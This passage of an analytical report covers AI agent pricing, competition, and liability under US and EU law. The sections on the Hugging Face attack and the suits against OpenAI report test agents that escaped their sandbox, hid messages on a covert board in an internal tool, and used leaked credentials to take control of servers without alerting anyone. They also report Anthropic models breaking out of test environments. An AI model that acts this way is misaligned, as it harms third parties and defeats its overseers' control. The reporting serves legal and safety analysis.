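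Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, gave this as a reason when he announced the change. He said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Next Web. He also said that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers who used its own products. Capacity is a separate problem from price, because when a company is short of computing power, one customer's overnight agent can slow everyone else's work even if its owner pays in full.

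Cherny may also have had a technical reason. According to longform.social, which is not a strong source, he said that outside frameworks bypass prompt caching. Prompt caching lets the host reuse its processing of the earlier part of an agent's growing prompt at the next step, as long as that part hasn't changed. If a framework keeps changing the beginning of the prompt, the host has to process everything again, so the same task costs more. This would help explain why Anthropic kept covering Claude Code on subscriptions but not OpenClaw, even though both can run for hours.

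The Decoder saw the change as evidence that flat-rate pricing doesn't work for agents that run nonstop. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) gave a broader explanation, that AI companies want to control their costs, their capacity and how people use their models.

The change was a commercial decision, and Anthropic presented it as one. Cherny's reported reasons did not include safety, and the change did little to make OpenClaw safer. Customers who paid the metered price could still let Claude run any command through OpenClaw without asking for approval, and subscribers could still run Claude Code in the mode that skips both approval prompts and the classifier.

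### Do the limits protect market position?

Jack FitzGerald, who has worked on competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, thinks the leading companies want to control much more than safety requires. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald (2026) notes that OpenClaw's users can switch models with a one-line command, while their memories, preferences and connections stay on their own computers. The model and the framework are therefore separable, so a company that sells them only as a package has chosen to do so.

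The package can be valuable to the company that owns it. An agent that reads someone's messages and manages their shopping builds the kind of profile that advertisers otherwise have to assemble from data brokers and tracking cookies. It can also steer the user towards the company's own products. The European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for demoting rival shopping services in its search results, but search users can at least see a page of alternatives. FitzGerald points out that an agent often makes a single recommendation, with little explanation. Switching to another agent also gets harder over time, because the new one would have to learn the user's habits and be reconnected to all of their accounts.

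FitzGerald concedes that agents made of separate parts are harder to secure, and does not accuse the companies of inventing the dangers. With separate parts, no single provider looks after the whole system, and users have to do more of the work. This gives companies a respectable reason to keep everything in one package.

A critic can accept the dangers, though, and still doubt that one company has to own every part. Anthropic's own engineering gives this doubt some support. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox, and Anthropic then released the sandbox software as open source, so frameworks it doesn't own can use the same protection.

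In its March paper, Anthropic also praised open standards for preventing lock-in and warned against letting a few gatekeepers take over the tools that agents use. It wanted AI companies to compete on the quality of their models and the safety of their products. Less than four weeks later, it stopped covering outside frameworks under its subscriptions.

These positions are technically compatible, because the standards remained open and OpenClaw could still call Claude. But a subscription that covers only Anthropic's own frameworks gives those frameworks a price advantage unrelated to quality or safety. If some people have to pay many times more to use Claude through a rival framework, it would have to be far better than Anthropic's to keep them.

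The companies can reply that they have been loosening their limits. Anthropic has given Claude access that the company would once have refused, made auto mode the default in Claude Code and let people start Cowork tasks while away from their computers. OpenAI started OpenClaw Enterprise and gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation. These would be strange moves for companies that were exaggerating the dangers to keep agents weak.

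This answers only part of the criticism, because FitzGerald's complaint is about who controls the agent, and most of the loosening took place inside products the companies control. A company can give an agent much more autonomy without making it any easier for users to switch to a competitor. OpenAI's support for OpenClaw answers the complaint better, because OpenClaw also runs competitors' models.

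Anthropic says the balance has shifted toward loosening restrictions because safeguards have improved and because not using agents now means giving up more. The second reason is partly commercial. Axios's account of companies hurrying to match OpenClaw suggests that competition affected the timing, though it doesn't show that anyone ignored a known danger.

### What could separate the motives

Cost would be the easiest motive to test. Anthropic could publish what the same task costs it through Claude Code and through OpenClaw, including the effect of caching. A large difference would support Cherny's explanation. If the costs were similar, charging more only for outside frameworks would be hard to justify, except as a way of favouring Anthropic's own. If the problem is heavy use, a company can limit how much computing each subscriber uses, whichever framework they choose.

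A restriction based on safety should depend on a framework's protections rather than its owner. A company worried mainly about safety would offer better terms to frameworks with strong protections, such as NanoClaw and OpenClaw Enterprise, than to OpenClaw with its default settings. It would also apply the same standards to customers who pay metered prices, since an agent that deletes the wrong files does the same damage however the customer pays.

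Knowing what a company measured before it relaxed a limit would help outsiders judge whether the safeguard justified the extra freedom. Anthropic has published figures for auto mode, which in its tests caught about 83% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and blocked roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. These figures would be more persuasive if they came from a shared, independent test, which Anthropic says the field lacks.

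A restriction is better evidence of concern about safety when it costs the company money than when it saves money. For example, Anthropic gave up sales in April 2026 when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of the damage the model could do. A refusal to let customers take their data elsewhere would suggest that a company wants to lock them in, because it is hard to think of a strong safety reason to deny them a copy of their own files. FitzGerald proposes a right to export memories, chat histories and files in a standard, human-readable format.

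Internal documents would probably be better evidence of companies' motives than any of these tests, and competition authorities can sometimes demand them. Italian and European authorities have imposed interim measures on Meta for keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. In a similar case about agent subscriptions, investigators could check whether the people who set the terms discussed security failures, computing bills or competitors.

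## Who is liable when an agent causes harm, and why does control matter?

A company that sells agents also has to consider who will pay when one of them causes harm. Courts will probably rely mostly on existing law on negligence, defective products and contracts, which they are only beginning to apply to agents. Under this law, liability depends partly on who could have prevented the harm, so a developer's control over its agent affects how much it may have to pay.

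The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that when a human agent exceeds their authority, the victim can often pursue both that person and whoever they worked for, but an AI agent cannot share the blame.

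Li considers the principle beyond serious dispute, while Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody can yet say who is liable. They are answering different questions. It is fairly clear that some person or company must answer for an agent, but much less clear which one. The word "owner" helps little when a user owns the computer, a foundation publishes the framework and Anthropic runs the model. In a case about Workday's hiring software, a California district court held in July 2024 that Workday and the employer using the software could both be directly liable for discrimination.

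Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, discussed liability for harm caused by AI agents at a conference in September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw. This question is harder because users rarely tell an agent to do the thing that causes the harm.

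California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI in question from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law does not make developers automatically liable, because a claimant still needs a legal ground such as negligence. Defendants can also still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was partly at fault, so a developer can blame a user who switched off the sandbox.

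### Negligence

Suppose a bookkeeper and a photographer share an office and a storage drive. The bookkeeper tells an agent to free up space, and it deletes the only copies of the photographer's work from the past season. The photographer loses $50,000 in refunds and repeat shoots. The photographer has never used the agent and has no contract with its developer.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The photographer would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of this kind. The obvious defendant is the bookkeeper, who gave a vague order to an agent that could reach someone else's files, but the developer probably has more money.

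Whether the developer owed the photographer a duty depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. Anthropic would struggle to deny that it could, since Claude Code's default rules cover this kind of deletion. OpenClaw's maintainers would too, because their documentation tells users to assume that the model can be manipulated. A company whose servers handle every request might also notice a pattern of deletions early, while an open project may learn of it only when users complain.

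Closed and open developers differ more in what they could have done to prevent or limit the harm. A company that hosts the whole agent could have required approval for deletions or kept the agent out of shared drives. Once it learned of the problem, it could have changed the rules for every user. OpenClaw's maintainers could have chosen a stricter default and published a fix, but they could not have made the bookkeeper keep the default or install the fix. A bookkeeper who ignored an available update would bear more of the blame.

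The photographer also has to show that better precautions would have saved the files. If the claim is based on a missing approval prompt, the developer could argue that the bookkeeper would have clicked "yes" anyway, since Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten prompts. The developer would have more trouble arguing that a sandbox around the bookkeeper's own folder would not have helped.

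Even then, the photographer might recover little. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damage to property. A court could also reduce the award because the photographer kept no backup.

Control can create a legal duty as well as help prove that a defendant neglected one. Under a long-standing American rule about contractors, someone who hires a builder but keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. If courts reasoned the same way about agents, a developer that kept the power to monitor, update and stop an agent could have more legal duties than one that gave up that power. Keeping control would then help the developer prevent harm but also strengthen the case against it if harm happened anyway.

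### How much care is reasonable?

The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known answer in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the attendant who should have been on board was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Care is due when:

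B < P × L

Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible because it was fair to expect someone to be on board during working hours. An approval prompt is a similar precaution, since it keeps a person involved in case something goes wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's agent runs 50 million sessions a year. Approval prompts would prevent 40 losses a year like the photographer's, at $50,000 each, or $2 million in total. They would cost the developer $0.8 million in engineering and lost sales. Per session, the expected preventable loss (P × L) is 4 cents and the cost of the prompts (B) is 1.6 cents, so under Hand's formula the developer should add them.

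A developer that cares only about its own money instead compares the $0.8 million with the part of the $2 million it would otherwise have to pay.

| Share of losses the developer bears | What it saves by adding prompts | What the prompts cost it | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1 million | $0.8 million | Gains $0.2 million |
| Two-fifths | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | Breaks even |
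| One-tenth | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | Loses $0.6 million |

The prompts prevent the same harm in every row, but the developer gains from them only if it bears more than two-fifths of the losses. A large company with paying customers and enough money to be worth suing is probably nearer the top of the table, while a free project whose licence disclaims liability is probably nearer the bottom. Their developers could care equally about safety and still have different financial reasons for choosing a default.

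The developer's share is fixed in the table, but under a negligence rule it depends on how much care the developer takes. If courts applied Hand's formula perfectly, a developer that added the prompts would owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, while one that left them out would owe the full $2 million. So even a selfish developer would spend $0.8 million to avoid paying $2 million.

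A developer that bears only a tenth of the losses therefore benefits from gaps in the liability system. Some victims never find out that an agent deleted their files. Others cannot afford to sue, or cannot prove that a prompt would have helped. The developer may also be too poor to pay, and then making it liable for a larger share would not change its incentives much.

The example also leaves out users' time. After the developer's costs, the prompts produce a benefit of $1.2 million, or 2.4 cents per session. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, 2.4 cents covers just under three seconds. If prompts take longer than that in an average session, they cost more than they save, and a court that counted users' time as part of the burden would not require them. A sandbox or an automatic reviewer could pass the same test more easily because it interrupts people less.

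The example also leaves out damage to the developer's reputation and the chance that users take less care when they expect the developer to protect them. It sets every loss at $50,000, although a rare disaster could cost more than all the ordinary accidents together. Courts seldom have numbers this precise, and they use Hand's formula more as a guide to reasoning than as a calculation.

### Product liability

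Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. The photographer would have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A product can be defective because the maker produced one unit badly, chose an unsafe design or gave inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a claim about an agent would probably concern its design or warnings.

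An agent's default settings are part of its design. Many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer alternative, and a developer that offers a read-only mode has already shown that one exists, as has OpenClaw's developer by offering an optional sandbox. Either developer could reply that the safer setting makes the agent less useful. The court would then weigh that lost usefulness against the harm the setting would prevent, much as in Hand's test. The developer would have a stronger defense if the bookkeeper had switched the protection off, because makers are often not liable for harm that results from a substantial change to their product.

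Courts have traditionally judged a product by its condition when it left the manufacturer's control. This works for a ladder, but the developer of a hosted agent keeps some control over it and can change it after release. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive accounts for this. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A manufacturer that retains control after the sale can be liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive would not help the photographer, because it covers lost data only if the data had no professional use.

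American law is less clear. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after using the company's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. This reasoning should help the photographer, because an agent's permission to delete files without asking looks more like a design choice than an idea. But this was a trial court's early ruling in a case about a chatbot, and other courts do not have to follow it.

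More rulings may come from Florida. In June 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on ten counts. The grounds include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If the court rules on the strict liability claim, it may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Contract

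If the bookkeeper has to compensate the photographer, the bookkeeper may try to recover the money from the developer. Their contract then matters, because developers use contracts to assign responsibility to the customer.

Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for judging whether Claude's outputs suit the intended use and where a person should review them. This is partly reasonable, since a school knows more than Anthropic about how it will use an answer. Anthropic similarly asks Claude Code users to accept responsibility before they first turn off its checks. OpenClaw's MIT licence goes further and disclaims all liability for the software.

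A contract can also cap what the developer owes. Suppose the bookkeeper pays $200 a month and the terms limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. The bookkeeper could then recover at most $2,400 of the $50,000. The photographer never agreed to the cap, so it would not limit the photographer's direct claim against the developer. The developer could ask its customers to reimburse it for such claims, but a small bookkeeping business may be unable to pay.

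Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap, for instance when the terms are grossly unfair or the company's fault was serious. Customers might also be able to challenge a cap because the developer still controls the agent. For example, someone who accepted responsibility for an agent that asked before every deletion could object if the developer later changed the default remotely so that the agent stopped asking.

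Contract law raises a separate problem when an agent makes promises. Li imagines an insurance claims adjuster whose AI agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. The law often protects outsiders who reasonably relied on a human agent's apparent authority. It is less clear when an AI agent can bind the person who deployed it, and Anthropic lists this among its own legal uncertainties.

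### What Anthropic tells investors, and what insurers will cover

Anthropic describes these uncertainties in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported on a version Reuters saw in September. The public version, Anthropic's *S-1*, followed on 26 October.

Anthropic's agents can have deep access to customers' systems and run for days at a time. In the September version, the company warned that such an agent could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. According to the Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, Anthropic said the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do. It also said the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

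*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the public filing also mentions possible claims for negligence, product liability, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law. Anthropic acknowledged that whether courts treat AI systems as products or services could affect how much it has to pay. It also disclosed that the FTC had demanded information about matters including product safety and security.

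Companies have good reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over any the company omits. The warnings therefore do not mean that Anthropic expects to lose such cases. They suggest that its lawyers would not rely on the contracts alone, which makes technical limits on agents more valuable to the company.

Insurance could make the risk easier to manage by turning an uncertain loss into a regular payment. But Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer could cover, and that the insurance industry as a whole may not have "sufficient capacity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

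Smaller losses are difficult to insure for other reasons. Li points out that agents leave few records and do not always behave consistently, so an insurer may be unable to establish what happened or estimate how often it will happen again. Li's example is Summer Yue's inbox, which OpenClaw emptied against her instructions. Which policy applies can also be unclear. A leaked password might fall under cyber insurance, while a mistaken settlement offer might fall under cover for professional errors.

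Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a broader exclusion for professional and management policies. An exclusion does not remove anyone's liability. If the bookkeeper's policy excluded the deletion, the bookkeeper would still owe the photographer the money, but the insurer would not pay it. Insurers could also offer cover on condition that customers use a sandbox or keep proper logs, which would give deployers a financial reason to restrict their agents.

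### The Hugging Face attack

The most prominent lawsuits so far concern agents that OpenAI was testing internally. The outline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes largely from a legal nonprofit's complaint, which drew on OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by the research group METR. Bot Mutiny summarises the complaint.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model without the classifiers it uses to block dangerous cyber activity in released products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, and they turned it into a covert message board. By 26 May, they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of Artifactory.

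OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later. The agents soon built another message board. On 10 and 11 July, they used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of servers.

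METR found reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but the agents did not try to notify a human. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

The limits on customers' agents could not have prevented any of this. OpenAI was the developer, host and deployer, and it had chosen to run the tests without some of its usual safeguards. It had no customer to share the blame with and no customer contract to rely on. A company worried about this kind of liability would do better to secure its test environments than to add approval prompts to its products.

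### The suits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own.

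However, AB 316 does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. The two days in July may be its best evidence, because the decision to resume testing looks much worse if OpenAI understood in early July how the agents had escaped than if it had only found a faulty tool.

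LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, because it brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This seems a less direct injury than Hugging Face's, but Hugging Face had not sued. LASST is asking for court orders rather than damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

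California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers harms to the public at large. Bonta says OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

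According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was, and Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details. The complaint also describes some other serious incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases holding health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

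California wants an order against unfair practices, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty could depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant only $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. An order restricting how the company tests models could cost it far more.

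In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found.

Anthropic's prospectus partly supports OpenAI's objection. Almazora reports that four of Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence of the models trying to evade human oversight, and it suspended some of its cybersecurity tests.

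But each company should expect a problem that the whole industry shares. Hand rejected a similar argument in 1932, when he held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios even though few others in the business supplied them. He reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. California's case rests on different legal grounds, so the court will not necessarily ask Hand's question, but comparing itself with other laboratories may not help OpenAI much.

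Control may also matter less for public nuisance than for negligence. In a 2004 case about pollution from dry-cleaning chemicals, a California appeals court asked whether the defendants had helped create the nuisance, and did not require them to control the polluted property. OpenAI would have trouble benefiting from the distinction between creation and control, since it created the agents and ran the tests. The distinction could matter more to a developer whose software causes harm only after someone else installs it.

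### When an agent visits a website, who is the visitor?

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered an agent working for an ordinary customer. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking law and the same California computer crime law that LASST later used. In March 2026, a judge issued a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of Amazon shopping accounts.

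The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, relying on how the assistant works. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next. The requests that reach Amazon come from the user's own computer. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, so it found Amazon unlikely to win on this point.

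The judges also interpreted ambiguities in the federal law in the defendant's favour because it is mainly a criminal law. They wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide Amazon's claims.

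An OpenClaw agent running on its owner's laptop looks much like Comet, and under this reasoning the owner would probably be the visitor. An agent that browses from its developer's servers is harder to classify, because a user gives the order but the requests come from the developer's computers. At Hugging Face there was no outside user, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would do little to help OpenAI in LASST's case. A California state court also does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

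The ruling covers unauthorised access and does not decide who is liable when an authorised agent acts carelessly. If Comet ordered a hundred printers instead of one, its user and Perplexity could still argue about negligence, defective design and the terms of service. But on access, the decision favours developers whose agents act from the user's computer, including those who gave up control over what the agents do there.

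## How does the law treat developers who release openly?

In the Comet case, it helped Perplexity that the requests to Amazon came from the user's own computer. Developers who release a model or framework openly are often further removed from its use, because other people run it on machines the developer never sees. They also attach a licence that disclaims liability. This distance and the licence protect them only partly, and European law is about to become stricter for those who release software as part of a business.

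### What the licence disclaims

The MIT licence, which covers OpenClaw, provides software "as is", "without warranty of any kind". Under its terms, the authors are not liable for "any claim, damages or other liability", whether the claim rests on contract, negligence or anything else. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Codex CLI and many open-weight models, has similar terms but makes an exception where the law requires one, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

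People who install the software accept these terms in return for permission to use it. Courts will often enforce the terms, particularly against businesses, but many countries limit what liability a contract can exclude. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and in California no one can exclude liability for their own fraud or wilful injury.

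A disclaimer, like a liability cap in a paid contract, binds only the people who accept it. If the bookkeeper's agent had been OpenClaw, the licence would not stop the photographer from suing its developers, though they may well have owed no duty of care to a stranger.

The Apache 2.0 license allows a company that redistributes software to offer its own warranty and charge for it. The company must do so on its own behalf and protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. A customer can therefore pay the company to accept responsibility that the software's authors have declined.

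### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products cause death or injury, damage property that is not used exclusively for work, or destroy private data. It applies to both cloud and downloaded software, and it treats AI system developers as manufacturers.

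No contract can limit this liability towards an injured person. Where the directive applies, the MIT disclaimer therefore does not protect developers from claims by injured people, whether or not they accepted it.

Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A commercial developer that told users, as OpenClaw does, to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model could still be liable if its agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may have to show only that a defect is likely.

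The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law to those placed on the market before that date, so read literally, neither covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the date to 8 December. Software already on the market stays under the old law unless it is later modified substantially enough to count as a new product.

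### When free software is exempt

The directive exempts open-source software only when it is developed and supplied non-commercially. Contributing code to an open-source project does not count as putting a product on the market, and in principle neither does publishing that code as a non-profit.

The directive can apply even to software that is free of charge. It covers products that businesses give away, for instance as part of a sponsorship campaign. It also covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

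The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies for the free framework, since it is a non-profit and nobody has to buy anything to use the code. Donations from companies such as OpenAI and Red Hat don't obviously change that. NVIDIA has a weaker case for its Nemotron models because it gives away the weights but sells the chips that run them. OpenAI gives away Codex CLI, but by default the program calls models that OpenAI charges for.

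Courts have not yet settled such cases, and heise's *Software providers beware* describes the scope of the exemption as still under discussion. Januschewsky (2026), writing in *Neue Produkthaftung* as a small software maker rather than a lawyer, would not rely on the exemption for a free tool on a company's own website, which seems prudent.

The directive defines open-source software by its shared source code and the freedom to use it. Open weights are not source code in the usual sense, and some model licences prohibit particular uses or exclude very large companies. A developer that uses such a licence may not qualify, even if it has no commercial purpose.

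A developer could also argue that model weights are not a product. The directive does not count information as a product, including "the mere source code of software", and a file of trained weights is arguably information too until somebody loads it into a program and runs it. The directive never mentions weights, but it aims to cover AI systems however people obtain them, so a court might reject this argument.

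### Liability that lasts as long as control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by connected services or by faulty or missing updates, if the manufacturer still has control over them. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

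The table applies these rules to three releases, all made in the course of a business.

| Release | What the developer still controls | Liability for defects that arise later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The whole service | Liable, including for failing to supply a necessary safety update |
| Downloadable framework with regular updates | The supply of updates, but not their installation | Liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, but generally not if the owner fails to install one |
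| Open weights that the developer no longer updates | Little, though a court might ask whether it could still supply a new version | Probably not liable, but still liable for defects present at release |

This gives a commercial developer an incentive to give up the ability to update its software, because doing so shortens the period in which it can be held liable. Users would often be safer if it kept that ability. The incentive is limited, because the developer remains liable for up to ten years for defects present at release, and a model that readily follows hidden instructions probably had that weakness when it was released.

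The definition of control creates another difficulty for open releases. A manufacturer also has control if it "authorises or consents to" a modification by somebody else, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the software. Read literally, the definition would give the developer control of every altered copy and make it responsible for all of them.

A court would probably not find that an open licence alone puts later modifications within the original manufacturer's control. The directive makes people who modify a product outside that control liable for it, and this rule would hardly ever apply to open software if the licence alone counted as control. Under the directive, a manufacturer also does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible. But a licence goes further by granting legal permission, and the directive does not directly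 address whether that is enough for control.

### Those who modify the software or build it into a product

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

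A firm might download a model, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and sell access to the result. This clearly increases the risk, but the change may not count as unforeseen, because a careful developer would have listed it as a possibility in its risk assessment. The firm could then argue that its modification was not "substantial", and its argument would be stronger if the original developer had been more thorough. The firm would still be responsible for what it sold under its own name, because the directive treats a company that puts its brand on a product as the manufacturer.

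Januschewsky expects that anyone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and supplies it to customers will count as its manufacturer. A business that only uses software internally does not become its manufacturer. It is less clear whether a business that substantially rewrites an agent for its own use does, because the directive can also apply when a company first puts a product into service.

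A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. If the software came from a non-commercial project, a person injured by a defect cannot use the directive against its developers, so responsibility falls on the first business in the chain, which can test the software, replace it or decide not to use it. If a commercial supplier made the software, both companies can be liable for the full loss.

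### How far member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law keeps the exemption for non-commercial open-source software. Austria had consulted on a draft but had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

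If a country misses the deadline, its old law stays in force for the time being. Directives bind governments, so an injured person normally cannot rely on one directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a 1980s statute as covering an AI agent in the cloud.

Claims based on carelessness also remain under national law. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

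### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act imposes duties on developers before anyone is hurt, and does not compensate victims. As adopted in 2024, it exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a practice it prohibits or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. An open agent for sorting email would usually be exempt from most of the Act, but would lose the exemption if somebody supplied it for screening job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk.

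Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A developer that publishes a model's weights and information about its architecture and use does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from closed developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers, whether or not the weights are open. Some of these duties are harder to carry out after an open release, because the developer can no longer see how people use the model.

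Somebody who modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for the modified version. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original training

If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴ to count as the model's provider under the guidelines, and few do. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that threshold, so a person could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

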